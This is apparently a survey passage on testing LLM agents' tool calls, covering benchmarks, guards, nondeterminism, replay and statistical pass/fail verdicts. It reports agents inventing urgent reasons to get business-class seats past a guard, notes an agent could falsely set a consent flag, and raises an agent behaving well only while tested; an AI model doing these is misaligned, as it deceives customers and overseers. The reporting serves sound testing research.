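Huang and colleagues used StateGen to generate 180 programs for the machine-learning library PyTorch, an MCP server for speech tools and a web service that stores user sessions. They removed 27 with poor descriptions and sampled 40 from each area to create StateEval, a benchmark of 120 tests. Test programs that GPT-4.1 wrote directly covered far fewer combinations of neighbouring calls than StateGen's did.

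| Language model | StateEval tests passed on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 25% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The models' familiarity with each API may also have affected the scores. GPT-4.1 passed 78% of the PyTorch tests, more than twice its score on the session service, which is much less widely documented.

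A StateEval description must be precise enough for a reader to reproduce the program, and averages 717 tokens (words or parts of words). The benchmark therefore tests whether a language model can turn detailed instructions into correct calls, but not whether an agent can judge that it shouldn't make a call, as the shop's confirmation rule requires.

### Language models as authors of protocol models

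Huang and colleagues had to model each API by hand. *Eywa* (Mondal, Singha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to model well-known network protocols, which the language model has learned about from standards documents, blogs and other text. The user describes each component of the protocol in a sentence, defines its inputs and outputs and specifies how the components fit together. The language model then writes the code for each component, and Eywa explores the resulting protocol model to generate tests.

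For protocols with state, Eywa also prompts the language model for a graph of the states and finds a path to the state being tested. For example, to test how an email server handles the `DATA` command after receiving a recipient, Eywa first sends the greeting, sender and recipient.

Because the model may be wrong, Eywa doesn't use the model's outputs to decide whether a test passes. It sends the same test to several implementations and looks for differences in their responses. A mistake in the model may waste tests or leave behaviour untested, but it won't by itself make correct software fail. In the slides for their conference talk, Mondal and colleagues report more than 110,000 tests of software for DNS (internet names), BGP (routing between networks) and SMTP (email). They found 33 bugs in 16 implementations, and 16 of those bugs were new, even though other researchers had already tested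 such software extensively using handwritten models.

The tradeoff is that Eywa can't guarantee coverage. The W-method's guarantee depends on a correct model, and a suite that covers every transition of Eywa's model can still miss a state that the language model left out. Comparing implementations also can't reveal a bug they all share.

Eywa's approach would be harder to apply to the shop's agent. A language model's training data includes a lot about email but nothing about this shop's cancellation rules. The shop also has no other implementations of its agent to compare it with. It could build several agents with different language models, but they might behave differently in ways the shop permits.

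### Comparing related runs

Sometimes a tester can't specify the correct output for an input but does know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Testers call the expected relationship a metamorphic relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that doesn't alter the sentiment shouldn't change the label.

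*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to tool calls. It rewords a request without changing its meaning and looks for wordings that make the agent act differently. In one example, a user asks a smart-lock agent that uses GPT-4o-mini to let Tom in for an hour from 10:00 the next morning. The agent calls the lock's tool with the date 29 February 2022, which doesn't exist. If another wording of the request produced a different date, the tester would know there was a fault without having to work out the correct date.

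The tester must also decide which differences count. Formally, Feng and colleagues look for any change in the sequence of calls, but an agent may be free to look up the guest list first in one run and not in another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead compares the final state of the system, such as whether the same meeting ends up in the calendar, which allows different routes to the same result. The tester must still interpret a mismatch carefully, because an agent that behaves randomly may respond differently even to the same wording.

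Metamorphic relations also can't detect an error that affects both runs. An agent that cancels orders without asking will do it for both "cancel A17" and "I don't need A17 any more", which satisfies the relation.

### Testing a rule or enforcing it

If a rule is clear enough to formalise, the shop could enforce it in code instead of testing whether the agent obeys it. AgentLTL can use the same rules to grade a finished run or to block a call before it goes out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that applies rules while the language model is still generating a call and can check a tool's current state as it does so.

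For rules about tool calls alone, a guard that blocks forbidden calls is usually the better choice. It blocks them every time, which no number of passing test runs can guarantee. It is also deterministic software with few states, so the W-method can test it thoroughly.

But a guard can't make the agent complete its task. In one travel task, a user asked for a business-class seat that the rules didn't permit. A guard called AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. Elkoussy and Perez found that blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models they tested. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four of the seven models among the three settings tested, which included no enforcement.

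MENTOR's guard also suggests a compliant call. Anand and colleagues tested it in four of the MANTRA domains. The table shows the percentage of tests that agents passed in all five runs, first without the guard and then with it.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Doctor's work in a video game | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
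| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Every score improved, but agents still failed many tests, so a shop with such a guard would still have to test the agent's work.

The confirmation rule is harder to enforce because it depends on the conversation. Code can detect the call to *confirm*, but it can't reliably determine whether "yes, I suppose, unless it's already shipped" counts as agreement. The shop could add a `customer_agreed` argument and block any call where it isn't true, but the agent would fill in that argument itself and could set it to true without the customer's agreement. In MENTOR's travel tasks, agents that couldn't get a business-class seat often invented an urgent reason for one.

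A guard could use a language model to read the conversation, but then it can make mistakes too. In an airline test, one such guard, DynaGuard, blocked 50 calls in a row because the agent had not obtained "explicit user confirmation". The manual required confirmation only for certain actions, and many of the blocked calls were harmless lookups. MENTOR uses a language model to label requests and tool results, but Anand and colleagues say their guard isn't suitable for tasks where the agent must interact with people.

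The rule is easier to test than to enforce, unless the shop uses a dialog box for the customer's answer. A tester who plays the customer writes the replies, and so knows whether each one means *yes* or *no* without interpreting it. The tester still has to determine whether the agent's message clearly asked about cancelling order A17.

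## Which assumptions nondeterminism breaks

The W-method's 14 tests prove the cancellation service correct only under certain conditions. In *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013) treat such conditions as the gap between passing a finite set of tests and conforming to the model. An engineer can usually meet these conditions for a tool server, but each is in doubt for an agent.

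| Premise | Where the 14-test suite relies on it | Does it hold for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reset | Every test starts in N | Restorable, with extra work |
| Finite state, with a known limit | The service has at most three states | Never met in a useful sense |
| A fixed system | All 14 tests examine the same service | Only if the tester controls the language model |
| A tester who can steer to every state | *open, cancel* always leads to P | Fails, unless the tester scripts part of the conversation |
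| Determinism, or else fairness | Repeating the same inputs leads to the same state | Determinism is restorable at a cost; fairness gives no usable number of runs |

### Resetting the agent's surroundings

A language model keeps no state between requests and has only the context the host sends each time, so the host can reset most agents by starting an empty conversation. If the agent has long-term memory, the tester has to clear that too.

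The agent's surroundings are harder to reset. For the cancellation service, a new order number is enough. But if the agent's lookup tool also lists the customer's past orders, the agent would see 19 cancelled orders by the twentieth test, which could affect what it does next. The tester would then need a new customer for each test or a fresh copy of the database.

Even a fresh copy of a test environment may not behave like the original. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) used AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4o in fresh copies of the environment, without calling a language model. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator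 before every step, 68 did.

Most of the gap came from printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. It fell from 26 runs to four when only database changes and test results were counted. A tester can't always ignore the text, though, because a live agent would read it and might act differently.

Two reconstructions with matching databases could still behave differently. In one run with 20 logins, they agreed on every check, but one had received the same login token every time and the other had received 20 different ones. When Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token, the first token stopped working in the reconstruction that had reused it and still worked in the other. The program kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, which the database comparison didn't cover. A tester who wants a reliable reset should therefore restart the tool servers as well as restore their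 data.

### A finite and fixed system

An agent has a finite number of states in the sense that a language model can read only a limited amount of text. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible texts of full length, which is more states than any W-method suite could allow for.

The suite also assumes that the system stays the same throughout testing. Gaudel and colleagues give the example of a "demonic" system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. This is more plausible for an agent than for a server, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it reads, and it may treat a test customer who only writes "yes" or "no" differently from a real one.

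The company hosting the language model may update it during or after a test campaign. The results then describe a mixture of two agents if the update came partway through, or an agent that no longer exists if it came afterwards. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records agent runs and stores the model version and sampling settings with each call, so that a developer can notice a change. This works only if the company changes the version name when it changes the model.

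An organisation can avoid silent updates by running a language model on its own hardware and keeping a copy of the weights. It must also keep the rest of the agent fixed, because the owner of a tool server can change the agent's behaviour by rewording a tool's description if the host passes that description to the language model.

### Where the variation comes from

Hierons notes in *Applying adaptive test cases to nondeterministic implementations* that a system typically looks nondeterministic because the tester can't observe everything that affects it. Much of the variation in agents' behavior fits this description.

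| Source | What differs between runs | How a tester can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random choice of each next token | Fix the random seed, or always take the likeliest token |
| Server batching | Rounding errors in the language model's arithmetic | Run each request alone, or use deterministic inference |
| Tool results | Stock levels, clock times, login tokens | Use fake tools with fixed answers |
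| Simulated users | The wording of messages from a language model playing the customer | Script the messages |
| Model updates | The language model itself | Keep a copy of the weights |

The "temperature" setting controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, the server always picks the token with the highest probability, which should make the output repeatable, but the output often still varies. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting.

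*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batching contributes to nondeterminism. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of this batch varies. The software on the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its calculations according to batch size, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. A different order can change the result because the computer rounds after each addition.

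If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Such a difference can change which token has the highest probability. Every later token depends on that one, so the two replies can diverge completely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a primary reason hosted language models seem nondeterministic.

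Other customers' requests are therefore a hidden input to the shop's agent. Tests run at night on a quiet server may never produce the batch sizes common during the day.

### How often repeated runs differ

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of repeated tool calls. It tested six language models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and booking a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, giving 1,140 runs. The temperature was 1.0, and the ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the variation came from the language models and their servers.

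To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

One change turns *lookup, cancel, confirm* into *cancel, confirm*, so their similarity is $2/3$. The average similarity over all tasks and models was 0.87, which is not the share of runs that were identical. On average, each model produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences in ten attempts at a task.

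Arguments varied more. The average overlap between the arguments of corresponding calls was 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 for deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The agents' final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether a run was correct. Many of the differences were in details such as search terms or date formats. The shop can't assume that variation in its own agent's arguments is benign, because if an argument changes from A17 to B20, the agent cancels the wrong order. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

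Other experiments measured whether repeated runs succeeded, without comparing their tool calls. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, using three language models in two agent frameworks at two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

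An agent's overall success rate doesn't show much of the variation on individual problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, given five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, which leaves 37.4% that it would sometimes solve and sometimes fail. A single run on any of those problems would pass or fail by chance.

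Two studies found that agents running at temperature 0 can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the same language model attempted them again under the same conditions. With another model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) did. *ReFold* (2026) repeated seven agent configurations on 50 tasks. In six, the total number solved changed by only one to three, partly because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. For example, one configuration solved 38 tasks in the first run and 37 in the second, losing three and gaining two.

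The tester can add variation too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to decide whether a run passes. When the judge graded the same recorded runs three times, the success rates for two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Complete reruns of two agents built on the same language models, with a new simulated user each time, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The comparison is rough because the configurations weren't identical, but it suggests that grading can cause a noticeable part of the variation in such results.

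### What fairness would cost

If a tester can't remove the variation, the theory needs a fairness assumption. The version in *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) requires the tester to know how many times to repeat the same inputs to see every possible response, but nobody knows that number for an agent.

Hierons also considers a weaker assumption, that every response the system can give at a particular step has a probability of at least $p$. A sequence of $j$ responses then has a probability of at least $p^j$. To keep the chance of missing it at or below $\delta$, the tester needs $m$ runs, where

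$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p^j)}$$

Suppose the agent breaks the confirmation rule in 1% of runs of a certain test. The tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once ($p=0.01$, $j=1$, $\delta=0.05$). A suite of 14 tests, the same size as the service's, would need 4,186 runs. If each conversation took a minute, running them one after another would take nearly three days.

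| Rate of the violation | Runs of each test | Runs of a 14-test suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 406 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4,186 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 41,930 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 419,384 |

The last row also applies to a violation that requires two unlikely choices in succession, each with a probability of 1%. The run counts in the table give a 95% chance of detecting one particular violation. If each of the 14 tests could reveal a different violation, each occurring in 1 in 100 runs, and the tester wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, each test would need 561 runs.

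All these calculations require an assumed minimum violation rate. Without one, no number of runs is enough to rule out a violation, because it may be too rare to appear in them. An agent that breaks the rule in an average of one in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of passing 299 runs.

Hierons proves a general version of this. A tester who knows nothing about the probabilities can be sure of having seen every possible response only after seeing every response that the test has a branch for. In a test of the shop's agent, one branch ends in *fail* if the agent calls *confirm* after a "no". If the agent never does this, the tester can never be sure that it won't.

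The standard sampling method for language models gives every token a probability above zero, although some servers exclude the least likely tokens. Unless a server does this or a guard blocks certain calls, an agent can make any tool call at any step, even if the probability is negligible. Under ioco, such an agent would never conform to a specification model that forbids even one call. A conformance relation that allows violations up to a set rate would avoid this.

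Testers can detect some faults without assuming fairness. If every response the agent can give in some situation is forbidden, as with an agent that always confirms immediately after *request*, a single run that reaches that situation will expose the fault. Testers call such a system *separable* from its model, and they can build finite suites that detect every separable system in a fault domain without the fairness assumption. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that usually follows the rule but occasionally breaks it.

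### Steering as a game

van den Bos and Stoelinga describe testing as a game. In each state, the tester and the system both choose an action, and the rules determine which of them takes effect. A test case is a strategy for the tester, and it wins if it reaches a chosen state whatever the system does.

When the system is the tool server, the tester has a winning strategy for every state in the three-state table. Sending *open* and *cancel*, for example, forces a conforming server into P.

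The game is much harder with the agent. Of the agent model's seven states, the tester can be sure of reaching only the idle state and the one just after a request. Suppose they want to reach the state where the customer has agreed to a cancellation. They send *request*, but they can't say *yes* until the agent asks a question. The model allows the agent to keep looking up the order forever, so the tester has no winning strategy for reaching that state.

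van den Bos and Stoelinga acknowledge that this is too pessimistic, because a real system isn't trying to defeat the tester. If the agent asks a question straight away in half of all conversations, the tester will soon get one. Each test just costs more. Suppose the agent calls *confirm* after 1% of the customer's refusals, and the tester can refuse only in the half of the runs where the agent asks. The violation then appears in 0.5% of runs, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 598 runs instead of 299.

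The tester could make the agent more likely to ask first by writing "Please check with me before you cancel A17." But this would remind the agent of the rule being tested, so it might follow the rule in the test and break it for a customer who gives no such reminder.

Scripting the first part of the conversation is a better way to steer. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, where they test an agent that helps drivers with their cars. A stub for the language model, which they call a mock, greets the driver and checks the vehicle. The test then switches to the real model, and the driver asks to book winter tyres for the following Monday. The test passes if the agent calls the tools for listing and booking appointments with the right arguments.

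The shop could likewise script the agent's question about order A17, have the customer answer "no", and let the real language model continue. Every run would then reach the important decision. But the language model might never have produced the scripted beginning itself, so if it then calls *confirm*, the tester has found a fault in a situation that may not arise in live use.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call for a theory of agent testability based on how well a tester can control and observe an agent. Replaying a failure is part of the same problem. They point out that when an agent fails once and then passes, a developer may be unable to tell whether a defect, random sampling or something in the environment caused the failure.

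### Making the language model repeatable

One remedy is to remove the variation in the language model itself. Engineers can use batch-invariant computation, in which the GPU software adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), SGLang and vLLM, two widely used systems for running language models, support it.

The software that makes output deterministic is slower. In the *LLM-42* experiments, one request that needed deterministic output could force its whole batch onto this software, reducing tokens per second by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. For a batch of 32 requests, the time to generate one more token for each rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

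Their system, CoRun, reduces this to 32.6 milliseconds by controlling batch size. It processes each new prompt alone, then fills every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. This works because most standard GPU software gives a request the same result in any position of a batch, as long as the batch size is constant. CoRun also ties the random numbers to each request, so sampling with a fixed seed is repeatable too.

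A small team that runs its model locally may not need any of this. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a local language model reproduced its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. A team using a hosted model has to rely on whatever reproducibility the provider offers.

With a repeatable language model and fixed tool results, one run of each test is enough, and a developer can reproduce every failure. But CoRun guarantees repeatability only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs all stay the same. A server upgrade could change the agent's replies even if the language model did not change.

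The guarantee also covers only identical text. To a language model, "cancel A17" and "please cancel A17" are different inputs, so a pass on one doesn't show that the agent will pass on the other. Suppose an agent broke the rule at random in 1% of conversations. Once made deterministic, the agent might break the rule every time for one wording in a hundred and never for the rest. The tester would still have to run many conversations, but with different wordings instead of the same one repeated.

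Even the usual reset makes tests harder to repeat. If the adapter starts each test with a new order number, the language model reads different text each time. To repeat a run exactly, the tester has to restore the database and reuse order number A17.

Setting the temperature to 0 may also change the agent's behavior too much for the test to be useful. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A team that uses a higher temperature in production should test at that temperature. It can still fix the seed to make a failure repeatable, but a passing result then applies only to that seed.

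### Replacing the language model

The other remedy is to replace the language model with a mock throughout the test. The tester then controls the choices the model would have made, and the remaining software can usually meet the W-method's premises. For example, the mock can call *confirm* immediately after a request, and the tester can check that the host's guard blocks the call.

Such a test gives the same result regardless of how the real language model would behave. An agent could pass every test of its guard, adapter and error handling and still ask customers the wrong question. Kohl and colleagues report 96% code coverage for their driver-assistance agent, but that figure includes only statements and branches in the program around the language model. They assessed their method through case studies and did not measure how many faults it finds.

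Mock replies are usually invented, so they may not resemble what a language model produces. Chronicle instead records the input and output of every call to the language model or a tool. A developer can later replay some of those calls from the record while running new code for the others.

Suppose the shop's agent once called *confirm* after a customer said no, and the order disappeared. The shop adds a guard and replays the incident with Chronicle, which supplies the language model's recorded call while the new guard runs live. If the guard blocks the call, the test passes, and the shop can rerun it after every code change without paying for a language model.

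Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents, such as an excessive refund and the deletion of an important file. They made 192 mutants of the guards. Tests that ran the guarded tool live caught 51, whereas tests that replayed everything caught none, because they never ran the guard's code. Of the 141 surviving mutants, 110 behaved the same as the original on the recorded input. For instance, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" makes no difference if the recorded amount is far above the limit. None of the survivors let the recorded harmful action through.

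Replaying a complete run gave identical results in all 20 repetitions, partly because the benchmark's agents used simulated language models. With a real model, replay becomes less useful once a code change makes the run depart from the recording. If the new guard blocks a *confirm* that originally succeeded, the recorded next message might be "Your order is cancelled", which is no longer true. To find out what the agent would tell the customer instead, the tester has to run the language model live from that point, and its replies may vary again.

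## Probabilistic conformance and statistical verdicts

Conformance under ioco does not depend on how often each output occurs, so an agent that calls *confirm* after one refusal in ten thousand fails, just as one that does so after every second refusal does. To tell them apart, a tester needs a definition of conformance that accounts for frequency.

### Adding probabilities to the model

Gerhold and Stoelinga add probabilities to ioco in a relation they call pioco. It applies to transition systems in which each transition leads to a probability distribution instead of a single state. After an input, the next state is random. When the system produces an output, both the output and the next state are random. The model assigns no probabilities to inputs, because the environment controls which input arrives.

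The model can still give a state several transitions, each with its own distribution, without specifying how often the system takes each one. Suppose the shop accepts two styles of agent. A cautious agent answers a *request* with *question* in 90% of conversations and with *lookup* in 10%. A quick agent answers with *question* in 40% and with *lookup* in 60%. The modeller gives state 1 a separate transition for each style, and an agent may follow either style or mix them.

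To calculate the probability of a trace, the theory first has to settle the open choices. It does this with a scheduler (also called an adversary), a function that takes the path so far and assigns probabilities to the transitions available next, or to stopping. For a scheduler $E$, the probability of a path grows by one factor for each choice:

$$Q_E(\pi\,\mu\,a\,s)=Q_E(\pi)\cdot E(\pi)(\mu)\cdot\mu(a,s)$$

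Here $\pi$ is the path so far, $E(\pi)(\mu)$ is the probability that the scheduler takes transition $\mu$, and $\mu(a,s)$ is the probability that this transition produces action $a$ and leads to state $s$. If the scheduler picks the cautious style with probability $p$, then after a *request* the probability of *question* is

$$0.9p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.5p$$

A tester sees traces but not states, so the theory adds up the probabilities of all paths with the same trace to get a trace distribution. Each scheduler produces one, so a model with open choices has many. In the example, *question* can have any probability from 40% to 90%.

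Let $Trd(s,k)$ be the set of the model's trace distributions for schedulers that stop after $k$ events. For one of these, $D$, let $outcont_i(D)$ be the set of the system's trace distributions that agree with $D$ on the first $k$ events and then add one more output or silence. Then

$$i\ \mathbf{pioco}\ s \iff \text{for every } k \text{ and every } D\in Trd(s,k):\ outcont_i(D)\subseteq outcont_s(D)$$

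This has the same form as ioco, with sets of distributions in place of sets of outputs. An agent that asks in 70% of conversations satisfies the condition after *request*, because a scheduler with $p=0.6$ gives the same proportions. An agent that always asks conforms under ioco but not under pioco, since no scheduler can raise the probability of asking above 90%. For systems and models without probabilities, the two relations coincide.

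### Testing the frequencies

One run can't show how often a trace occurs, so the tester records many. The system fails if any run produces a forbidden output, as in ioco. If none does, a statistical test compares how often each trace occurred with the frequencies the model allows.

Gerhold and Stoelinga (2017), in *Model-based testing of probabilistic systems*, use the chi-squared statistic for this comparison:

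$$\chi^2=\sum_\sigma\frac{(n_\sigma-m\,P_D(\sigma))^2}{m\,P_D(\sigma)}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs, $n_\sigma$ is the number that produced the trace $\sigma$, and $P_D(\sigma)$ is its probability under the trace distribution $D$. A large value means a poor fit. The tester looks for the scheduler that makes $\chi^2$ as small as possible, and the system fails if even that value exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the significance level, which is the chance of failing a correct system that the tester is willing to accept.

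Suppose the tester sends *request* in 100 conversations and records only the agent's first output. With two possible traces and a 5% significance level, the threshold is 3.84.

| *question* | *lookup* | Best value of $p$ | $\chi^2$ | Statistical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 29 | 0.62 | 0 | pass |
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 2.78 | pass |
| 97 | 3 | 1 | 5.44 | fail |

The agent in the second row asked more often than expected under any scheduler, but the excess is small enough to be due to chance. If one of the 100 outputs had been *confirm*, the agent would have failed without a statistical test.

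In a larger model, finding the best scheduler means minimising a ratio of polynomials, which is NP-hard in general. Gerhold and Stoelinga did this with numerical software. They generated and ran the tests with JTorX, a later version of TorX, and recorded 100,000 runs of each of three programs.

One program simulates dice, using the computer's clock to choose between a fair die and a loaded one. It failed when tested against a model with only the fair die, and passed against a model that left the choice between the two dice open. The best scheduler picked the fair die 49.8% of the time.

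Another program implements the FireWire protocol, in which two connected devices toss coins to decide which of them leads. Gerhold and Stoelinga made four mutants with biased coins, and all four failed the statistical test. The subtlest changed a probability from 50% to 49% and had a $\chi^2$ of 99, against a threshold of 17.28. The correct version scored 9.34. Ordinary ioco testing would have missed the mutants, because a biased coin still produces only permitted outcomes.

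*Model-Based Testing of Stochastic Systems with IOCO Theory* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2017) also covers random delays in continuous time. Such a model could specify how long an agent's replies should take, as well as what they should be.

### Why pioco is a poor fit for agents

FireWire's designers chose its probabilities because the protocol needs them in order to work. The shop, by contrast, has no reason to require that an agent ask first in at most 90% of conversations, and might well prefer the agent that asked in 97 out of 100. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as "often distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one query can have several acceptable responses, but this doesn't require each response to occur with a particular probability.

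The modeller could leave the probabilities out, but the statistical test would then have no proportions to check. Gerhold and Stoelinga illustrate this with a model of a music player that may play either of two songs. Without probabilities in the model, a player conforms however often it picks each song.

Some agent requirements specify a probability distribution. If the shop wanted its agent to offer a survey to a random tenth of customers, pioco would suit that requirement well. Such requirements are rare, though, and the confirmation rule doesn't specify a distribution.

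Like ioco, pioco does not tolerate rare violations. Every scheduler of the model gives a forbidden output a probability of zero, so one *confirm* after a refusal fails the agent. If the modeller added that *confirm* to the model with a probability of 1%, an agent that never did it would fail the statistical test. To tolerate rare violations without requiring them, the modeller would have to offer a choice between a transition where the violation has a probability of 1% and one where it has a probability of zero. Schedulers could then mix the two to produce any rate up to 1%. This is a legitimate use of pioco, but it only sets a ceiling on the violation rate, which a tester can check much more simply.

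### A ceiling on the violation rate

Let $q$ be the probability that a test conversation breaks the rule, and let $q_0$ be the highest rate the shop will accept. The agent conforms if $q\le q_0$. It may use the permitted outputs in any proportions.

Someone has to choose the ceiling $q_0$. At 1% and 10,000 refusals a month, the shop would accept up to 100 wrongly deleted orders a month. According to Huo and colleagues, teams that test agents currently set acceptable failure thresholds project by project, without a common standard.

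If the agent breaks the rule at rate $q$, the probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$q_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx2.996$. A hundred clean runs therefore show that the rate is below about 3%, 300 that it is below about 1%, and 3,000 that it is below about 0.1%. This reverses the earlier calculation of how many runs it takes to see a rare violation.

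The bound rises to about 1.6% with one violation in 300 runs and about 2.1% with two. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 runs with no violations, 473 with one and 628 with two.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound when the agent breaks the rule often. The agent passes if the upper bound is no higher than the ceiling and fails if the lower bound is above it. If neither is true, the verdict is inconclusive. With a ceiling of 1%, some possible results are:

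| Runs | Violations | What the result shows at 95% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | rate below 3.0% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 3 | rate above 0.8% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 4 | rate above 1.4% | fail |
| 300 | 0 | rate below 1.0% | pass |
| 300 | 1 | rate below 1.6% | inconclusive |

With only 100 runs, no agent can pass, however good it is. A team that can't do more runs has to either raise the ceiling or accept an inconclusive verdict.

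*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool that uses the same three verdicts but starts from a required pass rate. The tool calculates a 95% Wilson confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. For example, if the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs. After 200 runs the agent passes, because the interval's lower limit is just above 85%.

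For a rule the agent should almost never break, such as one with a required pass rate of 99%, this method takes 381 clean runs instead of 299, mainly because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Adding a few runs after an inconclusive verdict and checking again makes errors more likely, because each check is another opportunity to reach a wrong verdict by chance. Suppose a tester applied the rule above after every run to an agent whose violation rate was exactly 1%. The chance of a false *fail* within the first 35 runs would be about 8%, even though each check has at most a 5% chance of one.

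The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows for a check after every run, and Bhardwaj adapts it to agents. The tester chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, for example 1% and 5%, and keeps a running score:

$$\Lambda=v\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01}+c\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx1.609\,v-0.0412\,c$$

where $v$ is the number of violations so far and $c$ is the number of clean runs. The score is the logarithm of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable one does. If the tester wants error rates of about 5% in both directions, testing stops when the score reaches one of two limits:

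$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx-2.944\ \text{(accept)}\qquad\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx2.944\ \text{(reject)}$$

If there are no violations, the score reaches the lower limit after 72 runs, and the tester accepts the agent. One violation offsets 39 clean runs, so an agent with one violation needs 112 runs to be accepted. Two violations in the first eight runs lead to rejection.

By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 107 runs on average if the true violation rate is 1% and about 64 if it is 5%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs 181 runs, and it accepts the agent if there are at most four violations.

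After 72 clean runs, the formula for clean runs still gives an upper bound of 4.1%, so acceptance doesn't show that the rate is below 1%. The test controls errors only at the two chosen rates, and an agent between them may be accepted or rejected. An agent that breaks the rule in 3% of conversations has an 11% chance of starting with 72 clean runs. A shop that wants evidence for a 1% ceiling should make 1% the *unacceptable* rate. With 0.2% as the acceptable rate, accepting the agent would take 366 clean runs.

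### Running many tests

A suite contains many tests, and each one can fail a good agent by chance. If 14 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false failure, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx0.51$$

A team that held back a release whenever one test failed would therefore hold back a good agent about half the time.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the 14 tests, so each may have a false-failure rate of only $0.05/14\approx0.36\%$. Bhardwaj uses a refinement called the Holm–Bonferroni method. It uses each test's p-value, which here is the probability of seeing at least as many violations as were observed if the agent's true violation rate were exactly at the ceiling. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/14$, the next with $0.05/13$, and so on, stopping at the first that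 exceeds its threshold. Only the tests before that point count as failures. The chance of any false failure stays at or below 5%, and the method can detect more real failures than the Bonferroni correction.

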